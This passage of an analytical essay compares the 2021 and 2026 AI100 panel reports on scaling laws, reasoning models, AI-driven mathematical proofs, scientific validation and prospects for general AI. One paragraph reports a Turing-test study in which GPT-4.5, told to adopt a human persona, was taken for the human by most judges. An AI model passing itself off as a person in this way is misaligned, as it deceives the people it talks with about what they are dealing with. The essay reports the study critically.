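Finally, the gains from scaling became predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grew. A company could train several small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger one would perform before paying to train it. The paper appeared 20 months before the 2021 report. Soon after the paper, GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many adjustable settings as its predecessor, publicly demonstrated that a much larger model performed better, as the curves implied.

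### What the scaling law says

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. *N* is the number of parameters, the settings that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because people's choice of words is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The researchers estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

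The first row of the table below uses the size and training data of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their conclusions. Each later row has ten times the parameters (N) and ten times the data (D) of the row above it. Training compute is roughly proportional to N multiplied by D, so each step needs a hundred times as much compute.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss (rounded) |
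|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.12. The second lowers it by only half as much, although it takes a hundred times as much compute.

The formula also shows why data matters. If a developer makes the first model ten times larger without adding text, the loss falls only to 1.891, a little more than a third of the improvement in the second row. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would not get below 1.853. In practice, Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on a wide range of tests, using about as much training compute but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

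The formula's exact constants are open to dispute. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original paper's charts and got different values. With their numbers, the step from the first row to the second lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12. The refitted formula has the same form and still shows diminishing returns.

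A small fall in loss can still bring a large gain in ability. Loss is an average over the tokens in a text, and most of them are easy to predict. Once a model has mastered spelling, grammar and common facts, much of the remaining improvement has to come from the few tokens that depend on difficult knowledge or reasoning. Learning to get a calculation right barely changes a model's average loss, but it makes the model much more useful to someone who needs the answer.

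Small gains in accuracy at each step can also make an agent much more reliable on long tasks. If an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it will finish the task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time.

OpenAI has published figures that show the same pattern in real models. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reports in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of text that OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76, less than a quarter of a point below GPT-3.5, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are not comparable with those in the table, which come from different text.

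### The 2026 panel's answer

Smith quotes the 2026 panel's takeaway that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints". According to Constantin, the panel worries that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, are the clearest example of this shift. A developer starts with an ordinary language model and gives it problems with answers that a computer can check, such as sums or programming tasks. The model writes out its steps before it answers. A program then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Over many problems, the model learns to split up a task,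 check its work and try another approach when one fails. It can then use more compute on a harder question by writing more steps.

Repeated attempts can help too. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once. The benefit depends heavily on having a checker that can recognise a correct solution. A program can test code or verify a proof, but it cannot reliably tell whether a business plan is sound, so it is not surprising that AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics.

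People choose the problems and write the checkers, but the model finds its own way of solving them, so this is not a return to building in human ways of thinking. In Sutton's terms, developers who had already scaled up learning are now also scaling up something like search. Judging by the published takeaways, the answer to SQ12 has *changed in degree*, though a stricter judge could call the change a reversal. Both panels believed that general methods had worked and were meeting limits, but the 2021 panel expected hand-built parts to overcome many of those limits, while the 2026 panel puts more trust in other general methods.

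### Is data running out?

The case for a data limit is strong. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (2024) estimated that the public stock of human-written text suitable for training is about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

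The last row of the scaling table needs 140 trillion tokens, nearly half of this central estimate. One more row would need 1,400 trillion, more than even the highest estimate. Developers can train on the same text several times, but Epoch's figure already allows for that. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text, but that the benefit of further repetition faded.

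Developers can also train models on text that AI has written. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that such synthetic data was still not replacing real data in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It found more promise in choosing data better and improving the training after that stage. One model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This supports the panel's view that smaller models will matter more. But developers often train small models partly on the output of large ones, so progress with small models may depend on someone still building large ones.

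### Is compute running out?

The evidence for a compute limit is weaker. Stanford HAI found that the compute used to train leading models had kept rising, although reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years. That figure may miss the largest models, because frontier laboratories have stopped publishing their parameter counts. Money does not seem to be short either, as the 2026 panel reports that investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms.

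But under the scaling law, each further reduction in loss takes much more compute. If the compute for the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about a hundredfold in five years, enough to move down only one row of the scaling table. Ten years of such growth, starting from Chinchilla, would lower the loss by less than 0.2.

Even if the panel is right about the cost of staying at the frontier, that cost may not slow the spread of AI much. The price of reaching a given test score has been falling quickly as chips and algorithms improve, so last year's abilities can become very cheap even while the most advanced models become more expensive to train.

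Test scores measure ability imperfectly. A review described by Stanford HAI found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of questions in one mathematics test to 42% in another. A fall in the price of achieving a particular score therefore does not always mean that useful work has become cheaper by the same amount.

### Has pretraining stalled?

Twelve days after the 2026 panel's report came out, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, which seemed to contradict the warning about scaling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed set of material from OpenAI's codebase. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly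 seven times as fast.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka welcomed the figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, then published a curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also shows the loss falling over time. These two curves make it hard to conclude that pretraining has reached its end.

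In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the sudden change at OpenAI. The company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the curve bends at about the time of a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and used computing power that had been piling up. gw does not claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. That seems reasonable, since one company catching up could easily look like a new law of progress when only its data is available.

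Falling loss also does not show that more data and compute caused the improvement, because better algorithms can produce the same result, and the 2026 panel expects them to. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI's test material is code, so if the company has been training its models on more code, the figures may overstate progress in other kinds of writing.

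Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan stresses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This comparison is probably the best single piece of evidence for the 2026 panel's claim that progress has moved towards reasoning.

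The timing of progress at different companies also supports the claim. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, its pseudonymous blogger examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If so, reasoning has doubled the pace of progress once at each company, but that does not mean it will do so again.

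The two measures have also diverged in the other direction. OpenAI's loss at predicting text fell much faster in 2026, but broad measures of capability stayed on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

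### The same warning again?

The 2026 panel may well have repeated the 2021 panel's mistake. Both panels followed a period of rapid progress through scaling, and both concluded that the method was running short of data and compute. After the 2021 report, developers soon found fifty times as much text and much more money. In 2026 companies are investing heavily in chips and data centres, and OpenAI published its fastest improvement in pretraining less than two weeks after the 2026 panel's warning. Engineers have strong reasons to find ways around anything that limits their models, and a panel that reports only every five years is likely to miss some of those ways.

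The new warning, however, is probably better supported, at least about data. In 2021 the panel listed limits without saying how far away they were. Researchers have since measured the diminishing returns and estimated the stock of text. Another fiftyfold increase from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take 750 trillion, two and a half times Epoch's central estimate of the stock. The 2026 panel was also describing a change that had already begun. By the time it wrote, reasoning models had been on sale for two years, while the return to hand-built components that the 2021 panel expected had barely started.

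The warning is much weaker as a prediction that AI progress will slow down. A shortage of human-written text limits one way of improving AI, and developers now have several others. Pachocki expects there could be an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and Lorica notes that AI would contribute to those discoveries. The 2026 panel does not seem to expect a slowdown either, since its last takeaway is that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five.

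Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer about five months at the pace METR found for 2026, but nearly three years at the earlier pace. OpenAI's curve offers an early test of gw's view that the company was mostly catching up. If gw is right, OpenAI's progress should slow noticeably during 2027.

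## How did the answers on science, mathematics and opportunities change?

In 2021 the panel wrote that machines had yet to make mathematical discoveries of their own. By the end of 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years. This is the biggest change in the answers to SQ3, on AI's grand challenges, and SQ9, on its best opportunities. The 2021 panel cared more about whether AI could understand people and work with them, and progress on that has been slower and harder to measure.

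### The 2021 panel's list

AI100's 2021 panel began its answer to SQ3 with a list of challenges that the AI pioneer Raj Reddy set the field in a 1988 speech. The panel judged that researchers had fully or largely met four of them: a program that could read a textbook and answer questions about it, a world-champion chess machine, a car that avoids accidents and a telephone that translates. The two still open were mathematical discovery and a small set of machine tools that could make more tools from local raw materials.

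The panel added some newer contests. The goal of one is to build the first AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Another is to build a team of robots that can beat the football World Cup champions by 2050. A third, also for 2050, is to build an "AI Scientist" that chooses its own research goals, runs experiments and makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hiroaki Kitano, a panel member, proposed it in 2016.

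But the panel was wary of challenges with a clear test of success. It cited a finding from economics that when an employer can measure only part of a job, rewarding that part draws effort away from the rest. Similarly, researchers who tried only to raise accuracy on existing datasets had neglected the quality of the data and the fact that some errors hurt people much more than others. The panel therefore added four broad challenges that no single test could settle. These called for AI to apply what it learns to new situations, understand cause and effect, respect human norms and, above all, cooperate with people.

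### Mathematics before the 2026 report

The 2021 panel wrote in a footnote that computers could check proofs and find some by brute force, but that coming up with an interesting new conjecture and proving it "in a way humans understand" was still an open challenge.

Proof checkers were already useful to leading mathematicians. In December 2020 Peter Scholze was unsure about part of one of his proofs and challenged users of a checker called Lean to verify it. By June 2021 volunteers had confirmed that part. But they had translated the argument into Lean's language by hand, and the ideas were Scholze's.

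The Olympiad was the first of the panel's challenges that AI systems began to meet. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. One of them wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, but needed up to three days for a problem, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems within the time limit, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary English and people marked them, so they did not meet the challenge's official terms, which require proofs that a computer can check in ten minutes.

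Progress on research problems came first where a computer could score an answer. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to write programs, ran them, kept those with the best scores and asked the models to improve on them. One result was a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and the previous best method, from 1969, took 49. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) attributes improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades to methods that generate and score many candidates.

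Another popular source of problems was the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a University of Michigan project, an online database marked 555 of 1,217 Erdős problems as solved by 24 July 2026. People had solved many of these without AI, so the total does not measure AI's contribution. The collection is useful because it offers AI hundreds of short, precise questions of varying difficulty that experts already consider worth asking.

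By September, OpenAI had a batch of AI-generated results it had not yet published. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that nine researchers, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, formed a group to advise the company on how to release them.

The 2026 panel therefore had plenty of support for its takeaway, listed by Smith, that AI is already transforming mathematics, a field people had believed was beyond its reach.

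### How Lean settles whether a proof is correct

Mathematicians usually publish proofs as prose arguments, leaving out steps that other experts can fill in. Referees decide whether the argument convinces them, but they sometimes miss mistakes and can take years to check a long proof. If AI can write proofs faster than experts can read them, referees won't be able to check them all.

Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The two numbers are then 2*a* and 2*b*. The author proposes *a* + *b* as the *k* for their sum, and Lean checks that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) follows from the rules of arithmetic.

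A research proof may contain millions of steps like this. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because a mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. They also have to check that the proof does not depend on extra assumptions. Lean, for example, lets authors mark a missing step with a placeholder, but it can also list every assumption behind a theorem. Both checks take far less time than reading the proof. People can also run the proof through separately written checkers to guard against a bug in the kernel.

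### The Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, on 6 October 2026. Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture in 2002.

It concerns a kind of colouring puzzle in which a player gives each of many objects one of *k* colours. Each rule connects two objects, and the colour of either one determines which colour the other must have. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly by picking a colour for one object, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if it reaches a contradiction.

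The puzzle becomes much harder when even a few rules conflict. In some puzzles the best colouring obeys 99% of the rules, and in others it obeys only 1%. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, telling the two kinds apart is *NP-hard*, however close the two figures are to 100% and 0%. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

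The conjecture matters mainly for its consequences. One concerns the problem of splitting a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast method that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. Khot and three colleagues showed that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard if the conjecture is true. The AI proof therefore explains why three decades of work had failed to improve the guarantee, and it does the same for many other problems.

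Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Creating one goes well beyond the brute-force search used by the provers in the 2021 footnote.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, ten days after the 2026 report came out, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the proof in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The proof quickly confirmed the panel's warning, which Constantin quotes, that its report would soon be out of date.

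The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann published in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number *t* roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes are below a given number. For a trillion, the estimate is 37,607,950,281, which is 38,263 too high. Mathematicians wanted to know how large this error can get.

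Riemann connected the error to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum works only for some values of *s*, but mathematicians can extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The error in the prime count behaves like a sum of waves, one for each point where the function equals zero (except the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on). The real part of each zero determines how fast its wave grows. Riemann hypothesized that this real part is always ½, which would mean that each wave grows only about as fast as the square root of *x*.

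It follows that for any *x* above 2,657 the error is less than √x · ln x / (8π). When *x* is a trillion, this bound is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the count.

Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, had for years contained a formal statement of the hypothesis only a few lines long, so nobody had to read the whole proof to know that it was correct.

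The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is four more than the last. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results with separate computer checks in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). He also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines that had appeared on 25 November. Many published theorems that assumed one of these hypotheses now hold without the assumption.

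On this part of SQ3 the answer has reversed. The 2021 panel's main text listed mathematical discovery as unsolved, and it would be odd to say that these proofs contain no discoveries. A strict reader of the panel's footnote could still call the challenge open, because people had posed both conjectures long before and nobody can learn much from 17 million lines of code, although the shorter version should help. Claude also didn't work entirely alone. In a quotation published by Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

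### The four broader challenges

The 2026 panel does not name generalisation, causality, norms or cooperation as a grand challenge in any of its twelve takeaways, though some of the takeaways relate to these subjects.

The 2021 panel thought machines would probably need to combine statistical learning with formal logic to *generalise* robustly, or transfer what they had learned to a new task. It also expected that they would have to learn from a few examples, as people do. Language models can now often take on a new task from a description or from two or three examples, and proving an open conjecture is strong evidence that a system can go beyond what it has seen. The panel was also partly right about logic, since AI has made great use of Lean, a formal language for writing and checking proofs. But models generalise unevenly, and a system that does advanced mathematics may still misread a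 clock.

On *causality*, the panel wrote that models found patterns without learning what would happen if someone intervened, and it asked whether a system could learn this from text alone. Early results were mixed. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could tell which of two named quantities, such as altitude and temperature, caused the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Zhijing Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on abstract variables without familiar names, describing only how the variables were correlated. The models did little better than chance. The likely explanation is that the models had read about altitude and temperature but could not work out an unfamiliar case.

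Both studies predate reasoning models. The question has also changed, because agents no longer depend on text alone. An agent that changes one line of a program and reruns the tests is doing a small experiment on cause and effect.

*Norms* have turned out to involve two problems. The 2021 panel complained that chatbots made racist or sexist remarks where any socially competent person would know better. Developers have since trained models on people's ratings of their answers, which has made such remarks much rarer. The panel also argued that it was naive to look for a universal set of values to build into AI, because cultures disagree even about when killing is acceptable. It wanted systems to justify their decisions to a community and its institutions, not just explain how they reached them. Better ratings cannot settle whose values should count, and the 2026 panel's complaint that the public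 has had little say in AI suggests this problem is still open.

The panel identified cooperation as the overarching challenge. It gave the example of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. Programs played it well with other programs, but nobody knew whether their strategies would work with people. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero joined an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This showed that AI could make plans with people in ordinary language, at least when a game set the goals.

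The 2021 panel did not want cooperative machines to pass as people, so it suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human, with a test of whether a machine can converse fluently *without* being mistaken for one. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the older kind of test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). After five-minute conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was told to adopt a human persona, judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time, a result that would count as a failure under the panel's version.

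Taking mathematics and the broader challenges together, the answer to SQ3 has *changed in degree*.

### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prizes

The 2021 panel briefly mentioned AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In SQ3 it listed the program's 2020 success among the open challenges. In SQ9 it said AlphaFold had made "significant progress" on the protein-folding problem. It also predicted significantly more automation in chemistry and biology.

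A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold compares a protein's chain with those of related proteins. Two positions that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses many clues like this to estimate where the atoms are. In the 2020 test, organisers used proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so competitors could not look up the answers. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

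By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The panel's expectation about biology proved correct, though "significantly more" was not a hard forecast to meet.

In another takeaway Smith lists, the 2026 panel cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry as recognition that AI is transforming science. That description fits the half of the chemistry prize that went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, work that began long before modern AI. The physics prize mainly recognised the contribution of physics to AI, honouring John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for discoveries, mostly from the 1980s, that made today's neural networks possible.

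The prizes do not meet the AI Scientist challenge either, because people chose the problem and designed AlphaFold to solve it.

### Checking findings outside mathematics

The 2026 panel adds that AI is speeding up research while raising "many new scientific grand challenges". Validation is an obvious one, since AI can now produce findings faster than people can test them.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Zitnik points out that a computer can check many mathematical results at almost no cost, but a biomedical experiment is slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question. An AI that learns from experiments therefore gets rare, late and noisy feedback. Zitnik wants AI to keep reviewing hypotheses as results come in and to record which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists decide which experiments to run.

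A discovery from September 2026 shows the difference in speed. Torres describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found a previously uncharacterised enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeating stretches of DNA like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Human scientists then did all the biochemical work, and they still did not know what the system was for when Anthropic announced the find.

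One way to speed up checking is to let AI do it. Google's ScientistTwo takes a research problem from a human expert, runs experiments and drafts a paper. AI reviewers gave its papers higher scores than they gave human-written papers accepted at three leading conferences. That is weak evidence of quality, because the AI author and AI reviewers may share blind spots. A proof checker avoids this problem by applying fixed rules, but reviewing a paper requires judgement.

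Another approach is to pick questions whose answers are easy to test. Samuel Rodriques, who works on AI for science, published twelve "Millennium Problems" for biology, with answers that a standard laboratory could check within days or weeks. MICDE sorts problems by what is needed to solve them. Some need only better reasoning about existing data, and others need a large search using a model that scientists already trust. The Atlas covers both kinds but leaves out problems that need new measurements. AI cannot deduce those measurements however well it reasons, which helps explain why it has advanced so unevenly across the sciences.

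### Opportunities: from helping people to doing the work

In SQ9 the 2021 panel divided AI's opportunities into systems that help people and systems that work alone, and it devoted most of its answer to the first kind. It argued that people and machines have different strengths. For example, an AI might search clinical records for suitable treatments while a doctor talks to the patient about which one would fit their life.

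The panel admitted that in several recent studies, people and AI together often did no better than AI alone, but it hoped that better design would fix this. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone later combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone. Teaming up tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, probably because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. As AI improves at more tasks, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to pair it with a person, though there may be other reasons to keep a person in charge.

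The 2021 panel said summarisation and chat had "great potential" for giving people a healthy range of information and breaking filter bubbles. It described text generators such as GPT-3 as unreliable but thought they might make these conversations more natural. The panel picked out the right technology fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared, but had a much smaller use in mind. Elsewhere in SQ9, it came closer to how people use chatbots now, describing AI that helps someone fix a sink or cook a meal suitable for a diabetic.

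The 2021 panel's list of opportunities leaves out programming, even though its report says that language models could write computer code. The 2026 panel names software development, mathematics and the creative industries as fields that AI is already transforming. The 2021 panel also expected AI to take over many mundane and dangerous tasks "in the near future". This prediction has partly held up, since AI now does a great deal of routine work on computers but much less physical work.

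The panel blamed most delays on poor data and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations, rather than on the algorithms. For chatbots this was largely wrong, as the improvement since GPT-3 shows. The panel was more perceptive about the need for people to set goals. An AI running a wind farm can measure the energy produced, but someone has to decide how much noise the neighbours should put up with. Proofs involve no such trade-offs, which is one reason AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

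The answer to SQ9 has *changed in degree*. Both panels saw large benefits in science and everyday work, but the 2021 panel mostly imagined AI as an assistant, while the 2026 panel described whole fields changing because of it.

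## How did the answers on general AI and human intelligence change?

The 2021 panel thought general AI was still far away, and that AI might never reach it without a closer connection to the physical world. By late 2026, a single language model can write software, prove theorems and draft a legal letter without having a body. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something like AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks. But on SQ5, the 2026 panel found that AGI has no agreed definition or measure and that AI's abilities are uneven. On SQ4, it doubted that recent progress had taught us much about human minds.

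### General AI in the 2016 report

The 2016 panel did not treat general AI as a serious prospect. It wrote that AI systems were specialised and that each application took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". It said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon" and that one was probably not even possible.

The first of these statements was accurate at the time. A speech recogniser and a Go program might use similar methods, but a company that wanted both had to build each one separately. Now a company that wants to sort customer complaints can give a general language model a paragraph of instructions and often have something usable the same day.

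The 2016 report's panel explained that people measure AI against human intelligence because nothing else is as versatile. It listed what people can do, including using language, proving theorems, playing difficult games, summarising information, making art and music, and writing histories. In 2016, AI needed a separate program for each of these tasks it could do at all, but a single general-purpose system can now do all of them to some standard.

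Few people would accept that list as a test of AGI now. The panel had also noticed that people stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it, and used the usual term for this, the "AI effect".

### Three signs of progress in 2021

The 2021 panel wrote in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that all the leading applications of AI were still narrow. Its main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Later versions learned without copying human games, and eventually without being given the rules, but each trained program could still play only the game it had practised.

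The panel saw progress on three abilities that would make AI more general. One was self-supervised learning, in which a system learns without labelled examples, as language models do by predicting text. A related idea was to give a program its own motivation by rewarding it for exploring something new or for making a wrong prediction it could learn from.

Another was continual learning, which means learning one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Neural networks are bad at this because they store everything they learn in the same settings. Adjusting those settings for a new task can wipe out an old skill, a problem researchers call catastrophic interference. Some researchers had tried adding a mechanism that switches parts of the network on and off, so that a new task changes only some of the network.

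The panel also wanted systems to generalise, that is, to use what they learned from one task on another with little or no extra training. Researchers were working on this by training a network on many tasks at once, hoping it would learn things useful for all of them. It might then need only a few examples to learn a new task.

Self-supervised learning led to the most progress. The panel called transformers trained this way "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems", which was probably the best judgement in its report. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the panel's warning, under SQ12, that deep learning's dominance might be ending. Much of the later progress on generalisation was a by-product of this training, because a model that has learned to predict all kinds of text can often do a new task from a description.

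Developers have mostly worked around the problem of continual learning instead of solving it. They mix examples of many tasks in training so that the model doesn't learn one task last and overwrite what it learned about the others. They usually stop changing the model's parameters before releasing it. An agent can keep notes on its work, but it has to reread them each time it starts work.

### Does general intelligence need the physical world?

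The 2021 panel thought common sense was an important ingredient missing from AI. In common sense it included a vast store of mostly unconscious knowledge about the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to see that two situations are abstractly alike. The panel wrote that AI was still far behind people in all of these. It thought general intelligence and common sense would "perhaps" stay out of reach unless AI became "more tightly coupled to the physical world".

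The panel did not explain why a physical connection might be necessary. The argument it seems to have had in mind goes like this:

1. General intelligence requires common sense.
2. People get common sense by acting in the physical world and seeing what happens.
3. A machine cannot get it any other way, for instance by studying what people have written and filmed.
4. Therefore, a machine without a close connection to the physical world will never have general intelligence.

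Few people would deny that general intelligence requires common sense, and children do learn a great deal by dropping things. But the claim that common sense can't be learned any other way is weak.

Even people learn some of it in other ways. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked people how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Adults blind from birth gave much the same answers as sighted adults, and both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match more often than two cars. The blind participants were less likely to say that a banana is yellow, but they understood what an object's colour depends on. The study shows that people can learn from others much of what they cannot sense for themselves. It does not show that physical experience is unnecessary, because the blind participants still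 had bodies and other senses.

Language models seem to do this on a much larger scale. In a common-sense test called HellaSwag, a program reads the start of a description of an everyday event and picks the most sensible continuation from four. People score about 95%. GPT-3 scored 79% in 2020, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score as 95%. A multiple-choice test is a limited measure of common sense, but on this one the gap closed within two years of the panel describing AI as very far from people.

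Watching video also seems to teach models some of the physical regularities that children learn from experience. According to Stanford HAI (2026), researchers tested Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 on more than 18,000 videos and found that it could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. Simulating buoyancy does not prove that the model understands why objects float.

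A more telling experiment used a real robot arm. For *RT-2*, Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained a model on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots at work. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model that had learned mainly from the robot recordings. When the researchers asked for an object to use as an improvised hammer, it chose a rock. Here common sense from the web made a robot better at physical tasks, whereas the 2021 panel had expected AI to gain common sense from physical experience.

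A machine that can learn common sense from text and videos does not need a body to acquire it. The models still depend on human experience, as a defender of the panel could point out, because people with bodies wrote the text and filmed the videos.

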